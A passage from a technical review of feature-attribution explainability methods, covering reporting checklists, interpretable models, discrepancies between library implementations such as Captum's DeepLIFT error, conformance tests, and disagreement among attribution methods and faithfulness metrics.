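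For such narrow questions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries detect such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that change together, the number of queries grows to roughly 20,000, so the method soon becomes impractical as features are added. But an applicant who only wants to know whether a pay rise would help can find out by running the model again with a higher income.

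*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common local explanations give the user no information beyond the prediction when the user knows little or nothing about the model beforehand. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

Correlated features add a problem that a better method cannot solve. The two features in the earlier example are identical, so training could just as easily have produced a model that returns $x_2$. A faithful ranking would put $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, so it could not be stable, which requires the same order for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

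One solution is to stop scoring the two identical features separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributions for groups of features. If the two features count as one, both ways of filling gaps give the group 0.5. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference still gives it 1, because grouping does not change the reference.

### A checklist and a protocol

Sarpong and Commey turn these lessons into a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The first three items specify the question, the next four the method, and the last three the evidence. The table pairs each item with Sarpong and Commey's example, which uses TreeSHAP to explain a credit-risk model.

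| | What a study should report | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the exact output to explain | Boosted decision trees, probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing for display | The 14 columns of the credit data |
| 3 | The baseline or reference cases | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| 4 | The value function or perturbation distribution | Gaps filled independently |
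| 5 | The path or sampling strategy | Exact calculation through the trees |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties hold | Completeness, symmetry and several others |
| 7 | Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling error |
| 8 | The result of a randomisation check | Similarity below 0.1 to attributions from a randomised model |
| 9 | Scores for faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
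| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Most items take one line to report, but items 8 and 9 need extra experiments. The illustration does not meet item 9, which requires at least one score of each kind, because it gives no stability score. Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and do not test whether studies that follow it are easier to reproduce.

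However, even one item could help. Item 3 would have required Jang and Jo to state the baseline missing from their heart-recording comparison.

For cases in which two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest a protocol with four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with a larger budget, such as more samples.
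4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps leave no difference that could explain it.

The two Shapley results in the worked example pass the first step, and the second step explains the difference between them. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients usually fail the first step because Grad-CAM scores coarse regions and Integrated Gradients scores single pixels.

The protocol therefore has a weakness. Methods from different families almost never share all these choices, so a researcher who follows the protocol strictly will rarely report a substantive disagreement between them. If a doctor has two conflicting heatmaps of the same X-ray, the protocol can help explain why they differ, but the doctor still has to decide which question matters for the patient.

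Supporters of a common interface also reply that a checklist does not make code compatible. A team may record the baseline, path and number of steps for a PyTorch network and still need new code to explain a forest of decision trees. Another team can learn from the record exactly what to rebuild, but it still has to write the code.

Software could do part of the reporting. Alibi already stores the settings with each explanation, and Sarpong and Commey provide their checklist in machine-readable form. A library could fill in the baseline, number of samples and random seed automatically, but it could not determine whether the auditor is asking about the ethnicity column or about differences along ethnic lines.

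### Fewer methods, each with a stated use

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before setting goals and standards of success, so their results do not build on one another. Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to give new ad-hoc methods a lower priority, but they do not ask for a pause. They exempt research that studies the inside of networks for scientific understanding.

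Researchers used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

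The 77% also covers more than post-hoc methods. In the same count, half of the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanation. The figure is good evidence that explainability research favours novelty, but it does not measure how fast post-hoc methods are multiplying.

A second survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. The 24 who used attribution named 16 different techniques between them. When asked why they had chosen their method, 18 of the 34 said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 said it was popular. Only 10 mentioned rigorous research and testing. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of their explanations, and eight did not know which method to choose.

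Both sides of the debate can use these answers. Only four respondents complained that they could not find an easy ready-made implementation, which suggests that missing software is a smaller problem than missing guidance. But people who choose a method because it is easy to install are unlikely to report that it was hard to install. In addition, 13 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their existing systems. If people choose methods for convenience, a common interface could help by making better methods equally convenient, but it could also make it easier to run a method without thinking about the question.

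Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers on explainability. Its items are a precise definition of the goal, falsifiable claims, a faithfulness test suited to the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. It helps reviewers judge whether a new method has a purpose, whereas Sarpong and Commey's checklist helps readers interpret a particular attribution.

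Their example of a well-defined goal is counterfactual explanation. But a clear goal can still leave enough undecided to support dozens of methods, as shown by the 100 counterfactual methods that Keane and colleagues surveyed and by the effect of the distance function in the law-school case.

Defenders of rapid method development point out that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep-learning researchers could see their models make fewer mistakes, while explainability has no equally clear sign of progress. Their reply is strong as long as researchers cannot agree on tests, but a shared test could weaken it by showing which ad-hoc methods had succeeded.

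A more practical argument is that explanations already help people. In the survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said their method had helped significantly and 11 said moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found enthusiasm even among people who misread their explanations.

Belaid and colleagues raised a similar doubt in *Do We Need Another Explainable AI Method?* (2022). They collected existing tests of attribution methods into one benchmark so that users could find a method that already suits their task. With such a benchmark, it would be reasonable to expect the developer of a new method to show that it passes a test that existing methods fail.

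### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the position paper, proposed a more radical solution in a 2019 article. She urged developers to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead, such as a short list of rules or a points system for loan applications.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it in some cases, because an explanation that was always right could replace the model. The theorem by Han and colleagues is a related mathematical result, since its limit disappears when the model is as simple as the explanation. With an interpretable model, the rules that people read are the rules that produce the decision, so nobody has to test whether the two agree, and the explanation needs no sampling, generator or wrapper.

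Even in an interpretable model, a feature's importance can depend on the comparison being made. Suppose a loan score adds one point for every £10,000 of income. An applicant who earns £30,000 can see exactly how income enters the score, but income contributes three points only when compared with someone who earns nothing. Compared with an average applicant, the contribution might be zero.

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives slight support to Rudin's position. Nine further respondents had used only interpretable models, and seven of them said the approach had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who had used post-hoc methods. The group of nine is very small, and its members may have had problems that suited simple models.

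The main objection is that many models cannot be replaced. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that interpretable models are preferable where feasible, but note that language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable form. For these, post-hoc methods are often the only tools. A hospital that has bought an X-ray classifier usually cannot rebuild it either, and its engineers need to know whether the classifier in use responds to metal markers, which they could not learn from a simpler substitute.

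Rudin's argument is therefore strongest when a team is choosing a model for the first time and an interpretable one performs about as well as the alternatives. Even then, the team has to choose among many kinds of interpretable model, each with its own training code.

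## Does one method give the same result in every library?

All three remedies assume that a method's name identifies one calculation. If Integrated Gradients returns different numbers in two libraries, two teams may publish conflicting results even when they explained the same model and asked the same question. Supporters of the three remedies would respond differently. A library developer would want everyone to call one trusted version of the code, a benchmark builder would want a test that catches the difference, and someone who starts from the question would suspect an unstated setting.

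The evidence consists of a few small experiments. They support each of these responses in a different case.

### One metric, four sets of scores

Le and colleagues compared versions of a metric rather than of an explanation method. They chose infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input, because four of the libraries they reviewed implemented it, more than implemented any other metric.

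They took one image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the network from the paper that introduced the infidelity metric. Using Quantus, they explained the network's prediction with Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and GradientShap, a method that approximates Shapley values from gradients. They then scored the three explanations with the metric's original code and with three libraries: Quantus, Captum and InterpretDL. They left out the fourth library, XAI-Bench, because it did not specify its input format. They ran every program with its default settings.

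The first three columns of numbers are their results, where lower is better. The last column is the plain gradient's score divided by the Integrated Gradients score.

| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |

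For Integrated Gradients, the score from Quantus is more than 20,000 times the score from the original code. Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the libraries' different default perturbations, the random changes each program makes to the input. The size of these changes alone can have a large effect on the score. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, changes that are ten times larger make the prediction errors ten times larger. The formula squares these errors, so the score becomes 100 times larger.

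The definition of infidelity leaves the choice of perturbations open, so none of the four programs is necessarily wrong. But "infidelity" can refer to different quantities unless researchers describe the perturbations. This case therefore supports those who want researchers to state the question and settings first.

All four programs ranked the explanations in the same order, with Integrated Gradients first and the plain gradient last, but the gaps between the scores varied a lot. In Captum, the plain gradient scored 5% worse than GradientShap, while in InterpretDL its score was more than four times as high as GradientShap's. A researcher who used Captum might consider the two methods about equally good, while one who used Quantus would probably reject the plain gradient.

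The shared ranking is also limited evidence, because it covers three explanations of one image, and the plain gradient's map was visibly noisy. Explanations closer in quality might swap ranks. Le and colleagues did not repeat the test with identical perturbations, so they did not show that the defaults explain the whole difference.

They advise researchers to compare scores only within one library and to report the library's version and settings along with the metric's name. Libraries can also use different names for the same metric. According to Le and colleagues, Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus is the same as Captum's Sensitivity. However, Lee and colleagues call Captum's metric SensitivityMax, and an average and a maximum are different quantities. Even specialists can find it hard to tell which programs should give the same results.

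### One method, two maps of the same heartbeat

Peter and colleagues matched the settings and still found a large difference. They ran the experiment as part of a review of explanation software for time series, in which they narrowed 589 GitHub projects to six libraries: TSInterpret, tsCaptum, SIGN-XAI-2, Quantus, time_interpret and XTSC-Bench. They also searched the software that these six depend on and found no further candidates.

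Some of the six libraries reuse code from other libraries, so they contain fewer than six independent implementations. tsCaptum wraps Captum, and Quantus takes all of its explanation methods from Captum and two other libraries. XTSC-Bench builds on TSInterpret and takes its metrics from Quantus. Libraries that run the same code should agree, but their agreement does not show that the code is correct. After excluding methods with different parameters or framework support, Peter and colleagues could compare only five methods across separate implementations.

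The comparison used a network trained to distinguish healthy heart recordings from those with right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal. The network was about 97% accurate on test data. Integrated Gradients was run on it in TSInterpret, which uses Captum's code, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which uses code from the Zennit library. Both runs used 50 steps and a baseline of zero.

Across 443 recordings, the mean rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. No recording had a correlation above 0.5. Peter and colleagues also compared the 5% of points that each program ranked highest. On average, the shared points made up 0.26 of all points in the two sets combined, so each program's top set contained roughly 40% of the other's. Two random selections would share about 5%. The programs therefore agreed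 somewhat on the most important points but not on the overall order.

The other four methods (the plain gradient, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution) gave identical explanations when the parameters matched. The one metric that two libraries had implemented separately, the area under the ROC curve, also gave identical results. It measures how well the attributions separate relevant points from irrelevant ones.

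Peter and colleagues did not identify a cause. Three possibilities seem worth checking, but all of them are conjecture:

- One program may drop the minus signs. If attributions are spread evenly around zero, this would produce a rank correlation of about 0 and an overlap of about one third, which is fairly close to the observed results.
- One program may omit the last step of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. Captum has a setting for this, according to release notes collected by Safety CLI. With a baseline of zero, omitting the step would reverse the sign wherever the heart trace is negative.
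- The programs may explain different outputs, such as a raw score in one and a probability in the other.

Differences in how the programs space the 50 steps are a less likely cause, because they would normally produce small errors rather than a negative correlation.

Checking completeness, meaning whether the attributions add up to the change in output, could narrow the search. Dropping the signs or omitting the multiplication would usually make this check fail, but explaining a different output would not. Peter and colleagues do not report the check.

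In one recording, only Zennit's version highlighted the M-shaped pattern that doctors look for in this condition. This doesn't establish that Captum's version is wrong, because the network may have used another part of the trace, and a single picture that matches medical expectations is weak evidence about the code.

A checklist would not have prevented this mismatch, since the method, baseline and number of steps were all stated and were the same in both versions. A common interface would have revealed it only if someone had connected both versions to it and compared the results.

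### An error in Captum's DeepLIFT

Lee and colleagues did find a cause, a mistake in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, using their known-answer tests in XAI-Units. The test uses a hand-built network that computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Some features add the same amount to every raw score, so they cannot affect the probabilities. Suppose two classes have raw scores of 2 and 1, and one such feature raises them to 5 and 4. The first class has a probability of 0.73 in both cases, so a good explanation of the prediction should give the feature no credit.

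The paper that introduced DeepLIFT suggests achieving this by first explaining the raw scores, which gives the feature a credit of 3 for each class. The credits are then normalised by subtracting their average over the classes, which leaves 0 for both. Captum mistakenly applied a normalisation step when the user explained probabilities and none when the user explained raw scores.

Lee and colleagues measured how much credit went to the irrelevant features, with 0 as a perfect result:

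| What DeepLIFT explained | Error on the hand-built network |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, with Captum's default normalisation | 62.9 |
| Raw scores, without normalisation | 0.991 |
| Raw scores, with normalisation | 0.000 |

The 62.9 is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 80.5, so the error varied greatly between runs. The other methods in the same test had errors of 0.000 on the hand-built network. On trained networks, DeepLIFT's error with the default settings was only 0.002, so someone who tested Captum only on ordinary trained networks could easily have missed the mistake.

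Captum's developers have since removed the faulty normalisation step. In Captum's current source code, the rule for softmax divides the change in output by the change in input, as it does for other non-linear functions. Users who explain raw scores still have to subtract the average over the classes themselves to get the result in the last row of the table.

Lightrun's *pytorch captum large deeplift delta with bert explicit softmax init* reproduces an earlier discussion, from 2020, about problems with DeepLIFT on a language model. One user observed that the attributions added up correctly only when softmax followed the ordinary rule for non-linear functions, as it now does in Captum. Another reported that the sum of the attributions differed from the change in output by 1,294,020, but by only about 8.5 with a different normalisation.

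A method can therefore differ between two versions of the same library. A GitHub bug report describes another possible case. Captum's developers changed the format of some internal values between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 but apparently did not update DeepLIFT's rule for max-pooling, a common layer in image networks. As a result, the program used only part of the data it needed. The current code does not have this problem.

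Readers of older papers may struggle to tell which formula produced a given result. A paper may name Captum without its version, and Captum's release notes for version 0.8.0 do not mention the correction to softmax. Le and colleagues' advice to report the version therefore applies to explanation methods as well as metrics.

### When the result depends on how the network is written

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a different problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised when they introduced Integrated Gradients. LRP's results can depend on how a network is divided into layers, so even error-free code can produce different results for mathematically equivalent models.

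Suppose a model has two inputs that are never negative and simply returns the first one. A programmer could write it as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

or, with one intermediate step, as

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2,\qquad h_2 = x_2,\qquad f(x_1, x_2) = h_1 - h_2$$

At the input (1, 3), both versions return 1. The $z^+$-rule, a widely used LRP rule, passes relevance only through positive weights. In the first version, all the relevance goes to $x_1$. In the second, $h_2$ has a negative weight, so all the relevance goes to $h_1$, which divides it between its inputs in the ratio 1 to 3. As a result, $x_1$ receives 0.25 and $x_2$ receives 0.75, although $x_2$ has no influence on the output. The relevance scores add up to 1 in both versions, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

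The two versions are equivalent for Integrated Gradients because the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in both. But two programs that compute Integrated Gradients can still disagree, as the heart-recording experiment shows.

Because LRP depends on a network's layers, two libraries can return different heatmaps with the same LRP rule if they handle batch normalisation differently. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the values that pass through them. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, note that a program can replace such a layer with a small convolution or merge it into a neighbouring layer before running LRP. Neither choice changes the network's predictions, but LRP may distribute relevance differently.

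Rao and colleagues also tested how LRP depends on $\gamma$, which sets how much extra weight positive contributions receive. They arranged four pictures in a grid and measured how much of the positive relevance for a class fell on the correct picture. On two image networks, values of $\gamma$ up to 0.01 gave poor results, especially when they traced relevance back to the pixels, but larger values did well. A description of how LRP was used is therefore incomplete without the rules for each layer, the value of $\gamma$ and the treatment of batch normalisation.

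It is less clear how serious this is for ordinary networks. In another test, Rao and colleagues disconnected the other pictures in the grid from the output, so that any relevance assigned to them would be a definite error, and LRP was nearly perfect. They also show that a pixel without influence can receive a high score, but they do this by deliberately rewriting a network, much as in the two-input example.

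### How common the differences are

The published cases prove that a method with the same name can give different results in different libraries, but they provide almost no information about how often this happens. Peter and colleagues found a mismatch in one of the five explanation methods they compared. Even if those five were a random sample of all methods, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from below 1% to about 72%. The sample was not random, because each method had to exist in more than one suitable library. Peter and colleagues also state that their results do not establish how common the problem is.

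The bias could go in either direction. Researchers have more reason to report a mismatch than a match, which would make differences look too common. But many mistakes produce no error message, and when several libraries wrap the same code, they all inherit its mistakes, so comparing those libraries with one another would not reveal them.

This complicates the argument for a common interface. If every library called Captum for DeepLIFT, results would be easier to compare, but an error in Captum would affect every library. A second, independently written version takes more work to maintain but makes such errors easier to find.

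### Tests that could settle the matter

A conformance test checks whether a program computes what its documentation describes. For example, it checks whether a program called DeepLIFT follows the definition of DeepLIFT, not whether DeepLIFT is a good explanation method. People who disagree about the best explanation could still use such a test, so it is easier to agree on than a benchmark that ranks methods.

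The library tangermeme, which analyses models of DNA, already has one such check. Its tutorial *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares tangermeme's version of DeepLIFT/SHAP with Captum's. DeepLIFT/SHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several baselines, in this case 20 shuffled DNA sequences. The tutorial tests both versions on a model that predicts where and how strongly the protein GATA2 binds to DNA.

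For the model's estimate of total binding, tangermeme and Captum returned identical attributions, which added up to the change in output apart from tiny rounding errors. For its prediction of where the protein binds, the attributions missed the correct sum by 0.66 to 1.40 because neither library recognised a custom non-linear layer, and both treated it as linear. tangermeme displayed a warning, but Captum returned the same incorrect attributions without one. Registering the layer with tangermeme reduced its error to below one millionth. Reducing Captum's error to near zero required editing one of the library's internal lists.

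The mistake affected the conclusion as well as the scale. When the author inserted a weak version of the DNA pattern that GATA2 recognises, the incorrect attributions highlighted it and the corrected ones did not. The model's prediction showed little sign of binding there. A user who saw only the incorrect map would have had no obvious reason to doubt it, because it highlighted a familiar pattern.

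The developer of one of the two libraries ran this demonstration on a single model. Captum's current source code also has new rules for operations such as multiplication that its earlier method could not detect, so the failure might not occur in the latest version. But the example helps in deciding how much error a test should allow. Rounding errors stayed below 0.000001 on an ordinary processor and below 0.0001 on a graphics processor. According to tangermeme, an unrecognised layer will usually cause errors above 0.01. A limit of 0.001 would have separated the two kinds of error in this example.

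Checking the sum is not enough, because the total can be right while the shares are wrong, as in the LRP example. A fuller set of conformance tests would include at least four other checks:

1. Each program explains small hand-built networks for which the method's definition gives an exact answer. This is how Lee and colleagues found the DeepLIFT error.
2. Each program explains the same trained network and the same stored inputs, with every setting written out, and developers compare all the attributions. The stored inputs should already be preprocessed, so that differences in preparation cannot affect the result.
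3. Each program explains two versions of a network that compute the same function, for example before and after merging the batch normalisation layers. LRP may give different results, but its documentation should state which version it uses.
4. Each program runs once more with its default settings. Differences here would not necessarily be errors, but users would know that they cannot rely on the defaults for comparisons.

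To test whether libraries agree on a method that samples at random, such as LIME, developers need to either give each library the same stored samples or run each one enough times to compare averages. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new version of a library, since an update can introduce or remove an error.

Researchers could estimate how often implementations differ by listing every method and metric that has at least two independently written versions, running the tests on all of them, and publishing both the matches and the mismatches. Libraries that wrap the same code would count once.

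Le and colleagues have called for libraries to check their metrics against one another and against the original code. Their own example would be a good first test. Given the same network, explanation and list of perturbations, all four programs should return the same infidelity score. If they did, the default settings would account for the entire 20,000-fold difference. Otherwise, at least one program would be computing something other than infidelity as Yeh and colleagues defined it.

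## Can tests settle disagreements between methods?

Even if every library computed each method correctly, different methods would still often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Tests could settle these conflicts by showing which explanation is better, but only if the tests agree with one another.

### How much methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most compared the top five to ten features, checking which ones appeared, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the numbers assigned to features were not comparable across methods, so they did not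 treat different values as a disagreement.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
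- Rank correlation compares the whole order of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

The choice among these measures matters a lot. Suppose one explanation of a loan decision ranks four features in the order income, savings, debt, age, and another ranks them in the order savings, income, age, debt.

| Measure | Score |
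|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top one | 0 |
| Feature agreement, top two | 1 |
| Feature agreement, top three | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement, top two | 0 |
| Rank correlation, all four | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, all four | 0.67 |

In this case, the methods would disagree completely if a bank told applicants one main reason, but they would agree if it listed two reasons in no particular order.

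In their main experiment, Krishna and colleagues ran LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on datasets of criminal defendants (COMPAS), German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They gave the sampling methods enough samples that adding more barely changed the results, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement.

On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, partly because the data have only seven features and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71.

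The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. One would expect this pattern if the two pairs compute different quantities. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity to small changes, while the other two methods estimate contributions relative to a baseline.

Disagreement was greater on text. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure counts a word as agreement only when both methods choose it and give it the same rank, so Krishna and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. On the same articles, the plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words.

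For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, they chose it about two thirds of the time, but they chose gradient times input only 7% of the time.

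About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Others said LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data. None of these reasons involves testing whether the explanation is right about the model.

Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them by personal rules, such as picking a favourite method; five had no way to resolve them; and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity (faithfulness). Krishna and colleagues report in their introduction that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people.

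### Variation within one method

A single method can also give different explanations of the same case from one run to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and cases, drawing a new set of 100 background rows each time. SHAP uses these rows to fill in missing features. They repeated this across four tabular datasets and five types of model.

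In the paper's opening example, a network trained on German credit data rejects a loan application. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run gives savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

Hwang and colleagues built reference scales from random attributions and randomly shuffled rankings to judge whether the variation between runs was large. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the reference when measured by ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers, but many did when measured by overlap of the top three features. For one type of neural network, 24% of comparisons exceeded the reference on US census data, 28% on German credit, 30% on diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a large dataset of borrowers.

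Both results can be true because small changes in close scores can reorder the features. Suppose four features score 0.103, 0.102, 0.101 and 0.100 in one run, and 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 and 0.103 in the next. The distance between the two lists is less than 0.005, but the ranking is reversed.

The changes also affected the top-ranked feature. For the same network on Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Choosing background rows more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. On German credit and diabetes, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. High-confidence predictions could also have unstable explanations.

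The percentages depend on the reference scales, which Hwang and colleagues describe as pragmatic yardsticks. The share above the reference for distance is not directly comparable with the share for rankings. The change in the leading feature is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a reference scale.

One popular remedy is to replace the background rows with a few cluster averages. This made repeated runs much more alike, but it moved the explanations away from those computed with the full training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the clustered explanations differed from the full-data explanation by more than the top-three reference, compared with 6% of explanations that used randomly drawn rows. A stability test would therefore favour the clustered version, although its explanations are further from what many users want to know.

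Explanations also vary with how a feature enters the model. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without changing the trained model, Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before each prediction. Patel tried 3, 5 and 10 bands, drawn in two ways, and used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people.

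Repeated runs on the original ages served as a control for run-to-run variation. The change in KernelSHAP's score for age was 2.4 to 59 times as large as this variation across all six conditions. The change in LIME's score was larger than the variation in only two. Without the control, Patel could easily have mistaken noise in LIME for an effect of the age bands.

The model's decisions changed for at most 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% had a large change in KernelSHAP's score for age without a change in the decision. The feature rankings hardly changed, as the median rank correlation with the original explanation never fell below 0.979 and the top three features typically stayed the same.

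Hwang and colleagues found nearly the opposite, since their rankings changed while the overall distances looked small. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely cause is that Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run, whereas Patel's repeats changed only the random combinations of features that KernelSHAP tried. A study would have missed Patel's effect if it reported only rank correlation, and Hwang and colleagues' effect if it reported only distance.

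In both experiments, part of the variation comes from an unnoticed change in what SHAP is explaining, and neither study shows that its explanations are wrong. With three equal age bands, everyone under about 41 enters the model as a 29-year-old, so KernelSHAP is explaining a different input. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, the age bands have exactly the same effect as changing the person's age and the ages in the background rows. New background rows also change the average case that SHAP compares the applicant with.

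### When metrics rank methods differently

A user with two conflicting explanations might run a faithfulness metric and keep the explanation with the better score. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether such scores are consistent in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They applied four attribution methods to one network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. As a control, they included an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network.

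One of Tomsett and colleagues' metrics is the usual deletion test, which deletes the most important pixels first. Another deletes the least important pixels first and rewards a slow fall in the network's output. A third changes single pixels and correlates the change in output with each pixel's score. The team replaced deleted pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with average colours and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored worst, while deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, and the edge detector scored best.

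The metrics were also inconsistent from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with a statistic that equals 1 if the methods rank the same on every picture and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Good explanations should score high on both the single-pixel metric and the metric that deletes important pixels first, but the correlation between the two metrics ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for a gradient map.

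Tomsett and colleagues stress that their study covers one network and one task, so it shows that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. Later research found similar problems on a larger scale. The LATEC benchmark (Klein and colleagues, 2024) covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that conflicts between LATEC's metrics made the rankings of methods unreliable. It also cites research by Duan and colleagues in which the ranking of eight attribution methods varied markedly with the network, the data and the evaluation.

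The problem also affects explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two faithfulness metrics on answers to commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the metrics disagreed on whether to accept an explanation in 48% of cases. Two metrics that each independently accepted a random half of the explanations would disagree in 50%.

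In their own experiment, Elangovan and Ting used explanation methods to compare models. They trained three networks to read chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning, a later stage of training. They scored each pair of heatmaps by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that at least one highlights. They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

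| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, another member of the Grad-CAM family, and DenseNet201 looks most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks changed places, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. More overlap is not necessarily better, because fine-tuning changes a network and a faithful heatmap may have to change with it.

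### Comparing methods at the same layer

Some apparent differences between methods come from unequal test conditions. Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers from the final convolutional layer to the output, whereas Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network, from the pixels to the output. Rao and colleagues point out that this makes Grad-CAM's task easier. They adapted each method to run at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer, and compared the results at the same layer.

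The test used the grid of four pictures, in which a good heatmap for one class should fall on the picture of that class. The usual comparison applies Grad-CAM at the final layer, where it does well, and Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at the pixels, where they spread their scores almost evenly over the grid. When all three were applied at the final layer, the difference nearly vanished. At earlier layers, Grad-CAM did poorly. The trends were similar across seven image networks.

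Resolution also accounted for part of the difference. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients outscored Grad-CAM at the final layer once its pixel-level map was blurred, even though it still explained the whole network. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same grids from 0.3 to 0.78. However, blurring did not help every method on every network. It improved gradient times input on VGG19 but not on networks with batch normalisation.

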